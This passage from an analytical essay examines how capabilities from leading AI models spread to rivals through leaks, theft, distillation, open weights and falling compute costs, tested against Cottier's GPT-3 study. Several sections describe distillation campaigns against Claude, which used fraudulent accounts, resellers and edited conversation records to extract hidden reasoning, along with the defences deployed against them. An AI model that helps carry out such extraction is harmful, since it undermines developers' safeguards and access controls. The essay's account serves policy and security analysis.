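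Incremental research based on published papers continues, but more of the useful papers now come from followers. DeepSeek described the design and training of its V3 and R1 models in detail, and Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used almost the same design as DeepSeek-V3. The kind of diffusion cascade Cottier described can therefore continue among open-weight developers even if the leaders publish nothing. But it spreads only what followers already know, so a leader's secret methods have to reach them some other way.

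### Leaks and thefts

The first important leak came soon after Cottier finished. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. According to Meta, the second-smallest model, with 13 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on most tests. BLOOM had been worse than GPT-3, so the general public may well have first got a better model through this leak, about 33 months after the GPT-3 paper. Within days a programmer had published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop.

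Meta had shared OPT-175B in much the same way, but so far as Cottier knew, nobody leaked that model, perhaps because few people had the hardware to run it. Restricted sharing works only if every recipient cooperates, and more people have a reason to leak a small model. The LLaMA leak seems to have done Meta little harm. In July 2023 Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most companies to use.

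Known thefts have mostly involved know-how rather than weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The engineer had copied thousands of pages about the chips and data centres on which Google trains its models, while secretly working with technology companies in China. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

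These cases are too few to show that theft has become more common, but they show that evidence of it can take more than a year to become public. The Google engineer began copying files in May 2022, while Cottier was doing his research, but prosecutors didn't announce the charges until March 2024. The public learned of the OpenAI breach more than a year after it happened. These delays support Cottier's acknowledgment that his method was less likely to detect theft than publication.

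Cottier also expected that stealing a model would eventually become cheaper than replicating it, at least for the most capable hackers, such as those working for states. The best models now take far more compute to train than GPT-3 did, which makes replicating them more expensive. But a rival that wants a model's abilities may not need to steal it if it can train its own model on answers it gets by paying for access.

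### How distillation works

Distillation uses the same procedure as ordinary training, but the model learns to predict text that a stronger model wrote. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only these answers, which any paying customer can get, and not the stronger model's weights, its training data or any knowledge of its design.

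Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Researchers also applied it early to LLaMA, the model that had leaked. In March 2023, a Stanford group trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by a later version of GPT-3. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions about as well as OpenAI's model in a small comparison, and the whole project cost less than $600.

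That result made copying look easier than it was. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that people rated the answers of such imitations highly. The imitations had picked up the stronger model's style, but tests of knowledge and skill showed that they had closed little of the gap on tasks the training examples didn't cover. A developer still needed a good model of its own to start from.

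Distillation has since become more useful because reasoning models write out how they reached an answer, and a model learns much more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. Companies such as Anthropic therefore now show customers a summary of the reasoning instead. In an Anthropic experiment that 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the reasoning evidently removed only part of the benefit, though we can't say how much either version taught without the score before any distillation.

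A rival can also use a strong model in other ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes customers who had its model Claude generate tens of thousands of practice tasks, or mark another model's answers against a list of criteria. The marks can then guide reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. The learner here doesn't copy Claude's answers, and could in principle become better than Claude at the task.

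### The allegations against Chinese companies

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025. Days after DeepSeek released R1, it said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. A year later, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. Anthropic has published more figures. It does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies it accuses used fraudulent accounts and resellers, and that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

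The next table gives the numbers of exchanges that Anthropic alleges. The June numbers come from a letter to two senators, described in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The September numbers come from The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

| Made public | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude |
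|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million (May to July) |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they cannot be added. If the average answer were 2,000 tokens long, 151 million answers would contain about 300 billion tokens, as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain about a thousandth of that. A small set of well-chosen examples can still be valuable, but 150,000 exchanges could hardly account for most of what DeepSeek's models can do.

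The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had replied when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. In that article, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". According to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026), the US government accused Moonshot in July of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, and China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently.

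DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation more specifically in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company said it had not trained R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some text that OpenAI's models had written. Almost any developer that trains on recent web pages could make the same admission, so a little unintended distillation is now hard to avoid.

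The evidence that the companies queried Claude on this scale seems fairly strong. Anthropic says it matched internet addresses, payment methods and account details to particular companies, in some cases to named staff, and that other firms saw the same behaviour. It has not published the underlying data. How much the queries improved the resulting models is much harder to establish from outside. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' advances depend on them "in significant part", but it has an interest in the answer, because it competes with these companies and uses the same argument to call for tighter controls on chip exports.

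Anthropic says it was watching MiniMax's campaign when it released a new version of Claude, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. After GPT-3, rivals spent months working out what OpenAI had done and building something similar. If Anthropic's account is right, a follower can now begin learning from a new model within a day of its release, although it still has to train its own.

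Export laws do little to prevent this. Kevin Wolf, a former American official in charge of export controls, says in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that sending queries to a model doesn't count as exporting it. The White House called the practice unacceptable in an April 2026 memo, but the memo doesn't change what counts as an export. A bill to extend the controls to technology that foreigners use through the cloud was still in committee in June.

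Companies have therefore relied on their own defences. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has cut the amount of data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. 许 explains that API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the record of a conversation, which had been a way to extract hidden reasoning. Anthropic also uses software to detect extraction attempts, lowers the limits of repeat offenders and charges them for blocked requests. It says it gave up significant revenue by turning these customers away, and it fears that distillers will move to models with weaker protection. That fear seems reasonable, because a developer that sells answers earns money from distillers until it acts against them.

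### Why companies give their weights away

Most outsiders who obtain a strong model today get it because a company chose to publish the weights. Cottier expected something like this. He saw BLOOM, OPT-175B and GPT-NeoX-20B as a reaction against closed models, and thought researchers without access would keep asking for it until a richer developer, possibly Meta, provided it. The forecast came true, but the open-weight developers closest to the leaders are now mostly Chinese companies, which publish for commercial reasons that have little to do with researchers' requests for access.

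A company that is slightly behind can't easily charge as much as the leader, and foreign customers may not want to send their data to China. An analyst told Osmonbekov that American businesses in particular do not yet trust Chinese models. Downloadable weights remove part of the problem, because customers can run the model on their own machines. They also let other firms supply the chips. Moonshot said in July 2026 that demand for Kimi K3 was pushing its own chips to the limit, according to a headline cited in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). This explains why giving a model away can be good business for a follower when it would be costly for the leader, though it doesn't prove what any particular company intended.

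Reputation is another reason to publish. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company loses little by publishing and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work. Cottier's explanation of why laboratories published their methods in 2022 is similar. Chip makers also have a commercial motive to help models spread. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and it has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models. For a similar reason, Google lent chips to the students who copied GPT-2.

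The result has been wide access to weights and much less access to everything else. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights in August 2026, and that seven of those eight were Chinese. But none of 16 notable open-weight releases came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Someone who downloads such a model can run and change it, but would struggle to retrain it from scratch.

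Commercial motives for publishing can also disappear. A follower that catches up may start selling what it used to give away, and Alibaba has already kept some of its largest models closed. Cottier thought it more likely than not that deliberate spreading would fall off after five years, either because the leaders would be too far ahead or because even the followers would come to think publication too dangerous. The leaders show no sign yet of pulling that far ahead. Moonshot cut hacking data before it published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may be an early sign that followers are coming to see publication as too dangerous.

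### What the United States decided about open weights

Governments could close or at least narrow this route. In 2026 the American government considered doing so several times and mostly held back. A panel of officials approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. But in June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had delayed the step to avoid friction with Beijing. In July the administration was considering procurement rules and security warnings that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them.

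The administration also set up voluntary government testing of powerful models before release. On 4 August it told companies that American open-weight models would be exempt, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Chinese ones would be exempt too, according to 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models after all. The tests would still be voluntary.

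The industry is divided largely along commercial lines. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations signed a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely, while Google, xAI and Anthropic did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government tests for both open and closed models. Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. Zhou describes a bill that would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models, and a proposed defence act that would also cover models distilled from Chinese ones. Neither had become law by mid-October.

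All of these measures are limited because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. An American ban on Chinese models would reduce their adoption in the United States, but the files would still be on servers elsewhere, and anyone with enough chips could run them. To stop the models from spreading, the United States would have to persuade China to restrict releases, or keep American capabilities from reaching the companies that publish weights.

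### Models that outsiders cannot query

Restricting access to a model should slow copying in a way that secrecy about methods does not, because rivals can't distill a model they can't send questions to. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected partners, who were to use it to find and repair security flaws. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the Trump administration asked it to, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

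There is a little evidence that it does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases, which concerned distillation, involved Mythos or the similarly advanced Fable models. But Fable was on public sale for part of that time, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how often people try.

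What happened later with Mythos is less encouraging for the idea. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, reached the level of hacking ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos. Zhipu had published the weights by early September, about five months after Anthropic's announcement. That gap is only slightly longer than usual, since open-weight models lag publicly available closed models by about four months on average.

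Withholding may have gained so little time because only one company did it properly. OpenAI had a model nearly as good within about a month, and Anthropic itself began selling Fable 5 in June. Anthropic also alleges that Zhipu distilled the hacking skills of leading American models. If so, Zhipu didn't need Mythos, because it could learn from closely related and competing models. Restricted release would slow rivals more if every leading developer did it, or if one were far ahead. Even then, rivals would learn from the announcement what was possible, which is part of what they learned from GPT-3.

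A five-month delay can still be useful if defenders use the time. Lambert argued in early October that an accidental release of Mythos in April would have led to more hacking but not to a disaster. A few weeks later, after researchers had disclosed a run of serious software flaws, he mostly stood by this but was more nervous. Meanwhile, staff at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. Such work used to require rare skill, but now anyone with enough hardware can download a model that helps with it.

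### Whether the GPT-3 study missed the main routes

A critic could fairly say that Cottier studied the wrong things. He ranked publication, replication and incremental research as the main ways models spread, and much of his advice concerned papers, code and training settings. Someone who followed it in 2026 would watch what the leading laboratories publish, which is very little. Rivals may be learning more from the models' answers than they did from papers, and companies are publishing the weights of strong models to win customers.

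In Cottier's defence, he listed leaks, theft and open publication, and he mentioned attackers who rebuild a model by querying it. He predicted more secrecy and a greater incentive to steal. He also limited his ranking to the models he had studied, and distillation would have been of little use to anyone copying GPT-3, because the original GPT-3 wrote text much like the web pages it had learned from, which rivals could get for free. Models' answers became worth copying once developers had spent heavily on training models to follow instructions and solve problems step by step.

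The defence holds for the list of ways models can spread, but not for ranking them by importance. Listing them takes little evidence, and a forecaster needs to know which ones will matter. Nobody could have learned from GPT-3's spread how important distillation would become, because the conditions for it did not yet exist. The ranking could change again with TAI, particularly if its developer never sells access and rivals have to rely on spies, former employees and their own research.

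How badly Cottier's ranking has aged depends on how much Chinese developers owe to distillation, which is disputed. If they owe it little, incremental research is still the main way laboratories catch up, and the ranking has held up well. Anthropic's new defences could help to settle this. If Chinese developers have relied heavily on distillation, and other American companies protect their models equally well, open-weight developers should fall further behind during 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro is not evidence either way, because it appeared within two months of the first of these defences and Moonshot could have collected its training data before they took effect.

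## What it costs to train and run a comparable model

Developers copying a leading model can avoid some of the work through distillation, and can skip the training run if the weights are published, but someone always has to pay for chips. Cottier thought that access to compute would remain the largest obstacle to copying the best models until transformative AI, and concluded that limiting this access was a promising way to limit diffusion. If he was right, cost is one of the most useful parts of the GPT-3 case for predicting how transformative AI will spread. But his view of costs also gave him a reason to doubt that AI would keep spreading as it had.

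### The trillion-dollar system

Cottier saw "strong reasons" to expect diffusion to change a lot within ten years, and the first he gave was cost. If 2022 trends continued, a leading AI system would require an investment of about $1 trillion by 2032, even allowing for better chips. Perhaps only the American and Chinese governments could pay that much. Even if costs rose far less, they could still be hundreds of times higher than in 2022. Copying a model would then be much harder, and its owners would have more reason to keep it secret.

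OpenAI's final training run for GPT-3 cost about $12 million by Cottier's estimate. To reach $1 trillion in 2032, costs would have to grow by a factor of about 2.6 a year. A 2024 Epoch AI study led by Cottier found that the cost of final training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the factor at 3.5. That is consistent with its other figures, which show training compute growing fivefold a year and the computing done per dollar of chips growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

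The actual sums are smaller than these rates suggest. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data in *Old/New* shows that the most expensive training run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. That increase took a little over three years, so the cost only about doubled each year. If costs were on the path to $1 trillion, the most expensive run would already have cost about $3.5 billion. Part of the shortfall comes from accounting, because Cottier used rental prices for GPT-3 while Epoch AI spreads the purchase price of the chips over their working life. Companies also publish so little about their newest models that the most expensive runs may be missing from the data.

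The forecast for 2032 depends heavily on which rate continues. The table assumes a cost of $500 million in mid-2026.

| Growth per year | Basis | Cost of the leading run in mid-2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | Costliest known run since GPT-4 | $32 billion |
| 2.4 times | Leading models since 2016, as measured in 2024 | $96 billion |
| 3.5 times | Epoch AI's rate in November 2026 | $919 billion |

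Cottier's figure is therefore still possible, but only at the fastest of these rates, and there are good reasons to doubt that rate. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so training runs that grow fivefold double their share of the supply each year. Epoch AI notes that the whole industry's capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding it up further would require dramatic economic changes. The largest cloud companies account for nearly $700 billion of it in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A single system costing $1 trillion would cost about as much as the whole industry now invests in AI in a year.

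The cost of staying among the leading companies has risen faster than the cost of a single training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. In all of 2023 it was $433 million. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. These sums also cover experiments, failed runs and serving customers, and they show that one training run is now a small part of the cost of staying among the leaders.

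Costs have risen steeply, as Cottier expected, but the lag before open-weight models catch up has fallen from about two years to a few months over the same period. Rising costs have limited which developers can follow the leaders but have not slowed those that can.

### Whether compute is still the largest cost

Cottier estimated that compute for an average copy of GPT-3 cost 16 times as much as salaries. The 2024 study found a much smaller difference for leading models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47–67% of their development cost, research staff 29–49%, and energy the rest, so hardware cost between one and 2.3 times as much as staff. The two estimates count different things, because Cottier's covers only the people who worked on one project, and large companies employ many researchers whose ideas feed into a model. Still, applying the 16-to-1 ratio to leading models would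 badly underestimate staff costs.

Figures for whole companies are similar. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reproduced Epoch AI's estimates, reports that compute took 57–70% of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai (another name for Zhipu) in 2025. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion of its $9.7 billion total on compute. The Anthropic figures are approximate because Epoch AI took them from press reports that relied partly on the company's own projections.

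Compute is still the largest expense, but it may not be the largest barrier. A company with enough money can rent more chips within weeks if any are available, while building a team that can train a large model may take years. To find out whether compute holds followers back, we need to look at what happens to developers who have less of it.

### Why followers do not wait for prices to fall

The cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls over time, even as the leading model becomes more expensive. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples. Training a program to recognise images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3 would have cost at least $4.6 million at cloud prices in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a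 tenth of that. On these figures, the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year in the first example and 3.2 in the second, partly because chips became cheaper and partly because better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result.

If the cost falls by a factor r each year, a developer with budget b can afford a run that once cost B after

t = ln(B/b) / ln(r) years.

If a training run costs $1 billion today and its cost falls by a factor of three each year, a developer with $10 million must wait for the cost to fall 100-fold, which takes ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. A developer with $100 million could afford the run after about 2.1 years.

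If the cost of a comparable model falls threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of only 3^(1/3), or about 1.44, over four months, a typical lag for open-weight models. A follower that relied on falling prices alone would have to spend about 70% as much as the leader had. Chinese companies, which make most of the best open-weight models, seem unlikely to have that much money. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to *The finances of AI*.

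Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 show the difference more clearly. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 operations, or about 1,600 times as many as GPT-3 took. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out about six months later and performed at roughly the same level, but took only about one eighty-sixth as many operations as Grok 4. If efficiency improves threefold a year, six months of progress would explain a factor of 1.7. Using Grok 4 makes the gap look large, because xAI spent an enormous amount of compute to reach a level that OpenAI's o3 had reached three months before. But even if xAI wasted nine-tenths of that compute, a factor of about five would remain unexplained.

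Followers must therefore be doing more than waiting. They start work on their next model before the leader releases its own. They use methods that other open-weight developers have published, and add their own. They know from the leader's success which approaches are worth trying, so they run fewer failed experiments. Cottier assumed that such preliminary work cost at least as much as the final training run. Some also train on answers from the leaders' models, though how much they gain is disputed. Their training budgets then leave out part of the real cost, because another company paid for the model that produced the answers.

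This weakens the link between compute and diffusion. The formula gives a reasonable estimate of how long an isolated developer would take to catch up, but something closer to an upper limit for one that can read papers, download other models and buy access to the leader's model. The waiting time would again matter much more if TAI's developer kept both the methods and the model to itself.

### Public money

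Cheaper training has also made models like GPT-3 affordable for governments. In 2022 Cottier estimated a 10% chance that, within five years, a Western state agency would give an academic group at least $10 million to train a large language model. His one example of state funding was the French grant of about €3 million for BLOOM.

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $75 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, to build open models for scientists. Nvidia added $77 million. The NSF grant alone is more than seven times Cottier's threshold. Ai2 is not a university, but it works with several on the project, so the forecast has come true unless we read "academic" strictly.

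A Swiss project is more clearly academic. In September 2025, two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, 20 times as many as GPT-3. The state mostly contributed time on a public supercomputer, and whether that was worth $10 million depends on how we price that time.

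Cottier seems to have underestimated governments' interest, although one event he thought 10% likely doesn't prove his forecast wrong. He was right that a state would rather pay an existing group than build its own. But public money has not brought academics level with the leading developers. Two months before Apertus came out, xAI had used about 80 times as many operations to train Grok 4.

### Whether richer developers stay ahead

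The same improvement that helps a small developer catch up also helps a large one move on. Pilz and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let i be the money a developer spends on compute, f_h the function that turns money into operations, and f_a the function that turns operations into performance, p. Then

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so the same money buys more performance every year. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that each developer gets more for what it already spends. If training gets three times cheaper in a year, last year's $1 billion model now costs $333 million, but a company that still has $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $3 billion. That company is likely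 to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach them later.

In practice the leaders' advantage may be larger than this, because they raise their spending faster than others, keep some of their algorithms secret, and in some cases design their own chips. Their advantage will be smaller wherever performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task is no longer useful. In the basic model, each developer can use only what it has trained, although Pilz and colleagues later discuss published weights and theft. Their conclusion that everyone gains and the leader stays ahead fits the record since 2023 quite well, but the model does not show whether the gap grows or shrinks.

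Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it shrinks. They start from a scaling law that relates a model's error at predicting text, L, to its training compute, C:

L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The exponent is small, so each further reduction in error takes far more compute than the last. They then compare a "meek" developer, which spends $1,000 on every model it trains, with a leader that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times more each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4 times a year and algorithms that improve 2.8 times, which makes each dollar 3.92 times as effective annually. The leader's effective compute therefore grows 3.92 × 3.57, or 14 times, a year. If both start with compute C₀, the difference in their errors after t years is

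1070 × [(3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)].

Both terms shrink towards zero. The leader's shrinks faster, so the gap first opens and then closes. With a for the exponent 0.155, it is widest after

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (a × ln 3.57),

which is about 3.3 years. With their assumption that $1,000 buys 10^20 operations at the start, the gap is then about 0.20. After ten years it is 0.09, although the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much on each model. After twenty years it is 0.01.

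The result is sensitive to the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues say the gap would take about ten years to peak under an older scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.057. The leader's spending also can't follow this path for long, because after twenty years a single training run would cost over $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. This is less of a problem for the argument than it looks, since a leader that stopped raising its budget would be easier to catch.

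A more serious difficulty is that the error measures how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text. Leading developers now also use reinforcement learning, which can teach models skills that are not in the text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their argument holds for models trained this way. Their evidence from actual models is mixed. Among models in a fixed price range, the gap to the best scores had closed very quickly. When they compared models by number of parameters, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

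In July 2026 the three researchers and two colleagues qualified the argument. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that whether the gap closes depends on how we measure performance. Suppose P(C) is a measure that never falls as compute rises. They call it "meek" if, for any two growth rates b > a > 1,

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t grows.

A measure is "meek" if the slower developer eventually does as well as the faster one, and "mighty" otherwise. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit. A measure that has no upper limit and grows regularly enough is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C.

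The double logarithm comes from exponential growth. With a = 3.92 and b = 14, the logarithm of the leader's compute ends up about 1.93 times that of the follower's. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a constant difference of about 0.66, so any measure that grows at least as fast as log log C leaves a permanent gap. Since log log C grows extremely slowly, almost any useful measure without an upper limit is mighty.

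Two models can get closer on one measure while moving further apart on another. Suppose a model fails each step of a task with probability e, and one failure ruins the task. The longest task it can finish half the time then has about 0.69/e steps. The table uses invented error rates.

| | Error per step, follower and leader | Gap in success per step | Longest task, follower and leader |
|---|---|---|---|
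| Earlier | 1% and 0.1% | 0.9 points | 69 and 693 steps |
| Later | 0.1% and 0.001% | 0.1 points | 693 and 69,314 steps |

The follower has almost caught up in success per step, but the length of task it can complete has gone from a tenth of the leader's to a hundredth. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so these numbers are exaggerated, but the example explains how two sound studies of the same models can reach different conclusions about whether followers are catching up. The same effect may partly explain why AISI found a longer lag on long cybersecurity tasks than on short ones.

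Both kinds of measure matter for transformative AI. Karnofsky's definition sets thresholds, such as doing most jobs at about the cost of human labour. A threshold is a measure with an upper limit, since a system either passes it or doesn't. Followers should therefore reach it eventually if their effective compute keeps growing. But whoever is ahead at a given moment may still win a war, a market or a race to the next invention by being slightly better. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where a cheap phone can now beat the world champion but still loses to the strongest program.

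None of the three papers gives a reliable date for when followers will catch up. "Eventually" could mean decades, and Fogelson and colleagues stress that a gap may widen for a long time before it closes. Their basic case also assumes that the follower never raises its budget, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have spent more on each generation of models. Their model omits distillation too. Followers have caught up much sooner than the papers' models imply, for reasons those models leave out.

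### What export controls have done

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, so China is the best available test of whether a compute shortage holds developers back.

China is short of computing power for AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI also estimates that an American data center Amazon built for Anthropic has the power of 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, or about $50,000 per H100 equivalent. A Chinese developer that relies on domestic chips may therefore pay about 60% more for the same computing power, though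 both estimates are rough.

Huawei can't simply make more AI chips, mainly because they need a special kind of fast memory that China produces little of. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China itself makes in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI also says the software for Chinese chips is poorly documented and full of bugs, so most developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

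Stewart (2026) reports in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest about $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep export controls on chips, warned that legal sales could matter far more. It estimated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Chinese companies have also started to train models on domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that such chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones.

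Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of the leaders despite four years of controls. The controls may still have slowed them, since they might have taken the lead with all the chips they wanted. But their progress is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Cottier's claim, in which a developer with much less compute has to fall far behind. Fogelson and colleagues expect controls to delay abilities that have an upper limit, and to restrict abilities lastingly only where more performance is always worth having. So far the delay has been short. The chip shortage may limit how many people a Chinese company can serve more than it limits how good the company's best model is.

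### The cost of running a model

Cottier originally thought that a developer able to train a model would have little trouble running it. He based this on two hypothetical uses of a model like GPT-3. Generating as much text as 1% of Twitter's posts would cost about $160,000 a year, and helping a million programmers would cost about $2 million. He combined these and compared the result with the $13 million he thought an average developer would need to build the model, which gave 12%. Two other sources said that running models accounted for 80–90% of the cost of machine learning. They offered little evidence and had an interest in a high figure, so he didn't fully trust them and raised his estimate only to 20%, with a 90% interval from 10% to 68%.

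In February 2023 he wrote that better evidence had shown him he had "greatly underestimated" how widely companies would use the most successful models, and that running these took much more compute in total than developing them. Facebook devoted 70% of its AI systems' power capacity to running models, and Google had used about three-fifths of its machine-learning energy that way. SemiAnalysis had calculated that OpenAI spent more each week on running ChatGPT than it had spent on training the model. ChatGPT, released only in November 2022, soon had far more than a million users.

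Cottier's original figure, that running models costs about a fifth as much as developing them, still fits some developers better than others. According to estimates that Awesome Capital reproduced, 58% of Z.ai's spending in the first half of 2025 went on compute for research and training. Compute for all purposes took at most 70%, so running models took no more than 12%, or about a fifth of the development cost. A company that publishes its weights lets other firms pay much of the cost of running its models. The match with Cottier's figure is probably a coincidence.

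Running a single copy is cheap. In 2022, someone who rented eight A100 chips could run BLOOM for $240 a day and generate about 150 million words. Cottier estimated that 5,000 people had the skill to set this up, with a 90% interval from 100 to 45,000. One reader thought this estimate was far too low, because they had got a 120-billion-parameter model working in about five hours for $10.

Reasoning models add to the cost of each answer. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that o3 cost about 30 cents per question in early 2025, when it correctly answered 75% of a set of doctoral-level science questions. For the same money, BLOOM could have produced almost 190,000 words. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but somebody has to pay for the extra reasoning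 for every answer.

The extra cost of any particular answer does not last. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that by mid-2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got about the same score for $0.0004 per question. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a fixed score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year. The rate varies widely by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study that found the cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.2 on another. Tabarrok adds that falling prices make open-weight models less of a threat to the leaders, whose own models are getting cheaper too. GPT-5.6 Luna is a closed model, and customers who can buy answers at $0.0004 per question have little reason to run a rival's model themselves.

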